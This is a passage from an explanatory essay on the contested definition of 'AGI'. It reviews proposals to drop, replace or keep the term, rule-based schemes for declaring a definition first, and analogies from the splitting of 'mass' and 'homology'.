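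Goertzel's first remark is a weak objection, because a machine that could do everything he does, only faster, would satisfy most definitions based on human ability. His remark about creativity is a claim about what Astra can do. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that the same claim would be wrong about OpenAI's stronger internal model, at least in mathematics, but Astra only formalised and checked that proof after another system had found it. Anyone who thinks even the proof was uncreative would be disagreeing about the meaning of "creative", and would need to say what kind of result would count.

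## Proposals to drop, replace or keep the term

Some people would rather stop using the term "AGI" because so many arguments in 2026 were about what it means. Some think AGI was a bad research goal from the start. One proposal would keep the term but require anyone who claims to have built an AGI to state a definition first.

### A cloud seen from far away and from inside

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions, which looks like a single point from far enough away. In the early 2000s, when AI systems read postcodes or filtered spam, none came close to meeting any definition of AGI. People knew roughly what a speaker meant by the term, and the details didn't matter.

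Because AI's abilities are uneven, it now meets some people's definitions of AGI and falls well short of others'. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing when they talk about AGI. One means the reasoning model o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including being conscious.

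Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. She still considers some fuzzy concepts useful, such as love and justice. Dropping the term would not end the disagreement over dates, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed widely even when they all read the same definition.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving draws a different lesson from the same pattern. He compares AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination gets vaguer as the driver approaches, but that does not show that it was never real. For a driver leaving New York, "the Bay Area" is a good description of the destination. Closer in, the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and may not be sure where the region begins.

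Irving's comparison is a good argument against the claim that AGI never meant anything, but Toner doesn't make that claim. The comparison even supports her advice, because a driver who has already reached Oakland needs a more specific destination, such as a street address.

The comparison works best if the definitions of AGI are met close together in time. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart, which hardly matters after a drive of 3,000 miles. If AI met all the serious definitions within a few years of each other, a historian could reasonably write that AGI arrived in that period. If it met them decades apart, the term "AGI" would be more like "the Pacific coast", which includes both California and Japan. Existing forecasts do not settle this. The gaps between their dates for different definitions range from about five years to 69, and wording may explain much of the largest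 gap.

It also matters whether meeting one definition of AGI makes the others easier to meet. An AI that met one definition might speed up the research needed to meet the rest, which would bring the dates they are met closer together. It would help less if the missing abilities required slow work of another kind, such as building better robot hands.

### Toner's replacement milestones

Toner thinks people use "AGI" for two main purposes, one of which is to say that AI can still improve a great deal. For this, she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far enough away to indicate a direction. By her own argument, "superintelligence" can only be a temporary replacement, because it will have the same problem as "AGI" once AI gets close to it. One reader of her essay replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence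 were already appearing.

Others use "AGI" to predict that the world will change abruptly after a certain point. Toner asks them to name that point and explain why it matters, and she offers four examples.

| Milestone | What Toner thinks could or should follow | What reaching it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research and development | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | Whether AI progress still depends on human researchers |
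| AI is as adaptable as people | Massive and permanent job loss | Whether people who lose their jobs can move to work that AI cannot learn |
| AI is self-sufficient and no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people | Whether AI would stop working if people stopped maintaining it |
| AI is conscious or has moral status for another reason | A radical change in how people treat AI | Whether people can wrong an AI system |

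An AI could reach one of these milestones without reaching the others. It might do all AI research but be unable to run a power station, or be self-sufficient without being conscious. If someone announced that AGI had arrived, people would not know which milestone the AI had reached.

The replacements are still vague in places. "As adaptable as people" requires much the same choices about tasks and practice as Chollet's definition of intelligence, and it resembles the superhuman adaptable intelligence that LeCun and his co-authors proposed. Consciousness has no agreed test. People might also disagree about whether AI research was fully automated if AI ran every experiment but managers still chose the projects, though they would at least know to look at what the remaining people were doing.

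Toner quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore people and mean different things to different readers. She therefore also recommends vivid predictions, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Everyone would notice such growth, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

### Objections to AGI as a goal

Toner thinks the term was useful once. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field however much AI improves. They describe six "traps" that they think it makes worse:

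- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- **Bad science:** a vague goal makes it hard to say which result would count against a claim. Researchers have credited a model with "imagination", for example, because it could link objects to their visual context.
- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition can look purely technical but depend on a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
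- **Goal lottery:** researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money instead of its merits.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system being general and put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including handling many tasks and surprising people.
- **Exclusion:** a few companies with enough computing power set the goals for a technology that is supposed to serve everyone.

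*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls AGI a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as the word "cruel" does. A definition of AGI has to specify which abilities count and what it means for a machine to use them well.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case that these problems occur in AGI research, but a weaker case that the goal of AGI makes them worse. They rely on examples and earlier critiques, and don't compare AGI research with similar work with a different goal. Researchers in narrow fields such as image recognition also chase benchmark records.

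Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry spent heavily on expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this as a reason to pursue many goals at once. But according to Pennachin and Goertzel, AGI was itself a neglected goal when they adopted the term. The example can therefore also support pursuing AGI, since a field that gave unpopular goals a fair chance would have done more AGI research at the time.

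Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field adopt more goals, make them more specific, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose benefiting human beings. This is a better reason to build AI than "achieving AGI", but it is at least as vague. They suggest that democratic deliberation could settle what benefits people, but a similar process could also settle a definition of AGI.

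In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as a finishing line. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They conclude that an announcement of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

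They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious fault in each:

- Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the world as well as the system. An AI cannot replace medical researchers if society doesn't let it run experiments on people, whatever its abilities.
- Definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands, are hard to test. Systems have passed behavioural tests such as Turing's without having the humanlike qualities that the tests were meant to detect.
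- Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can improve benchmark scores without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, once they knew its effects. The term would still have meaning, just as historians can talk about the Industrial Revolution even though nobody alive in 1780 could have said when it would end. But a term that people can apply only in retrospect is useless as a warning or a contract condition.

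Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences is too strong. Until April 2026, billions of dollars depended on such a declaration under Microsoft and OpenAI's contract, although only because the companies had agreed to that. The one exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow to gradual change is AI that repeatedly improves itself, which they think could have some sudden effects. They want early warning of such self-improvement, and add that AGI could arrive long before it or long after. Their view is close to Toner's advice to watch for automated AI research instead of AGI.

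Hanna and Bender object on political grounds. They write that promises of AGI help motivate Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure investment announced at a press conference with Donald Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year and the Senate later removed. They also cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

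Schmidt's remark is the clearest example of their concern, because it uses an undefined future system as a reason not to deal with a present problem. The link between AGI and the ban is less certain, because a legislator could want to spare companies fifty different sets of rules without expecting AGI.

### What a rough goal can still do

Defenders of the term can reply that a goal doesn't need an exact boundary to guide people. Goertzel's AGI conferences brought together researchers who disagreed about methods but shared a rough aim. A government that expects AI to do most of what people do also has reason to plan for jobs, security and human control together. A list of separate capabilities might not show how these issues are connected.

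Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes for a definition of AGI, which require different amounts of precision. A definition that helps people coordinate can be vague. One for forecasting should refer to measurable trends, and one for triggering safety measures early can produce some false alarms. A definition that decides public claims or contractual rights has to lead independent judges to the same answer.

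Much of the disagreement over whether to keep or drop the term comes from the different uses people have for it. As a rough aim, AGI can help researchers and officials decide what to prepare for. Anyone who wants to use it as a trigger for action has to replace it with a more specific criterion. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this in their safety policies, which set thresholds for particular capabilities. Researchers also study how to control AI systems without deciding whether those systems are AGIs.

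### Declaring a definition first

Under a rule that Aguilera Briones proposed in June 2026, no one can judge a public claim that a system is an AGI until the person making it states a definition, the people or standard that the system is compared with, the tasks, and how someone will certify the result.

The proposal also rates definitions as high, partial or low on whether people can test them, whether they require breadth, whether they state if the system must act autonomously, whether the comparison is exact, and whether results stay comparable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who can change the rule.

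OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five questions. The definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues both get "high" on testing, breadth and comparison and "partial" on the other two, although they measure different things. Readers can therefore use the ratings to identify a vague definition, but not to choose between two clear ones.

Aguilera Briones does not expect better evidence to settle that choice either, and uses Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts to explain why. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) lists democracy, social justice and the rule of law among the usual examples. Such words express approval, as "intelligent" does, so people have a reason to fight over them.

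Gallie also required the rival sides to recognise a shared example of the concept. For AGI, the human mind is the obvious candidate, since most definitions start from it, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disputes over privacy help the concept adapt to new technology. Disputes over AGI might do the same, but people use the two terms differently. A court can decide whether a particular search violated someone's privacy, but people don't treat privacy as a milestone to be reached on some date. People do announce that AGI has been reached, and Aguilera Briones's rule is meant for those announcements.

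The claim that Aguilera Briones tested, that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, leaves out most of what the rule requires:

1. The definition could require a system to win at separate tasks or to have the full range of an educated adult's abilities.
2. The "well-educated adult" could be a typical graduate or a specialist in each task.
3. "Many" tasks could be a list fixed in advance or a selection made after seeing what the system does well.
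4. Nobody is named to run the tests, and there is no pass mark.

A complete version might define an AGI as a system that outscores the median university graduate on at least 90 of 100 tasks, which an outside body chooses in advance and grades. A system that wins on 93 tasks but remembers nothing from one day to the next would be an AGI under this definition, but not under the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires long-term memory. Both sides could accept both results and argue openly about which definition the term should have. The original claim avoids that argument by counting separate wins while using the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a complete set of abilities.

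The rule's main weakness is that a company can declare whichever definition its product already meets. The audit would reveal the company's interest in the result but would not stop the company from choosing that definition. No one can force people to follow the rule, either, and Huang gave no definition when he announced that AGI had arrived. The rule would have some effect if regulators and journalists refused to act on claims that did not follow it.

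### Terms that split

A term can be useful for a long time without naming exactly one thing. In Newton's physics, a body has the same mass however fast it moves, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, no single quantity has both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rest mass, which a body has when it is not moving, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

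m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the relativistic mass, m₀ is the rest mass, v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Rest mass stays the same at every speed, but momentum is relativistic mass multiplied by velocity. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion, so physicists before Einstein had no reason to distinguish them.

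No single quantity fits all of Newton's beliefs about mass. He thought the mass of a whole was the sum of the masses of its parts, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. If two 1-kilogram bodies collide head-on, each at 60% of the speed of light, and stick together without losing energy, the combined body has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms.

The philosopher Hartry Field used this example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Newtonians who said "mass" partially referred to both quantities, without definitely referring to either. On this view, a Newtonian statement is true if it holds for both quantities, as "A full bucket has more mass than the same bucket when empty" does. "Mass does not depend on speed" holds only for rest mass, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.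 Newtonians could therefore say many true things with a term that did not refer to a single quantity.

*Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) argues against Field that Newton was referring to rest mass all along, and was wrong to think that the rest masses of an object's parts add up to the rest mass of the whole. It also notes that most physicists now reject relativistic mass, so "mass" in physics usually means rest mass. A term that has split into two meanings can thus survive by settling on one of them.

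In 2001, every existing system had the same status under all the rival definitions of AGI, just as the two masses are almost equal at everyday speeds. So people could truthfully say that Deep Blue was not an AGI without choosing a definition.

The concept of mass split into just two quantities, which are connected by an exact formula, whereas AGI has dozens of definitions, and nobody can convert a score on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues into a share of economically valuable work. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, explains why the number of possible meanings matters. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams. The bag must contain ten coins, because the number of coins has to be whole. A small error does no harm here because the possible answers are far apart, but it would change the answer for a quantity that can take any value.

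Many slightly different definitions of AGI are possible. A definition can require a system to do 90% of tasks or 91%, to match the median person or the 90th percentile, and to cost no more than twice or five times as much as human labour. Nothing in nature makes one of these thresholds the obvious choice. Physicists could also weigh objects while they argued about mass, but in 2001 there was no AGI to examine.

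Biology offers a closer parallel in the word "homology", which two groups of biologists still use for different concepts. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, describes how the word came to express both concepts because biologists used it for different purposes. Those who compare species call two structures homologous if both come from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Those who study how bodies develop want to explain why the same structure keeps reappearing, so they also count repeated structures within one body, such as two vertebrae in the same spine.

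The term AGI could also take on different meanings for different purposes. Economists could use it for AI that replaces most workers, and psychologists for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Two economists with the same interest in work could still disagree about whether to measure it by jobs or by wages.
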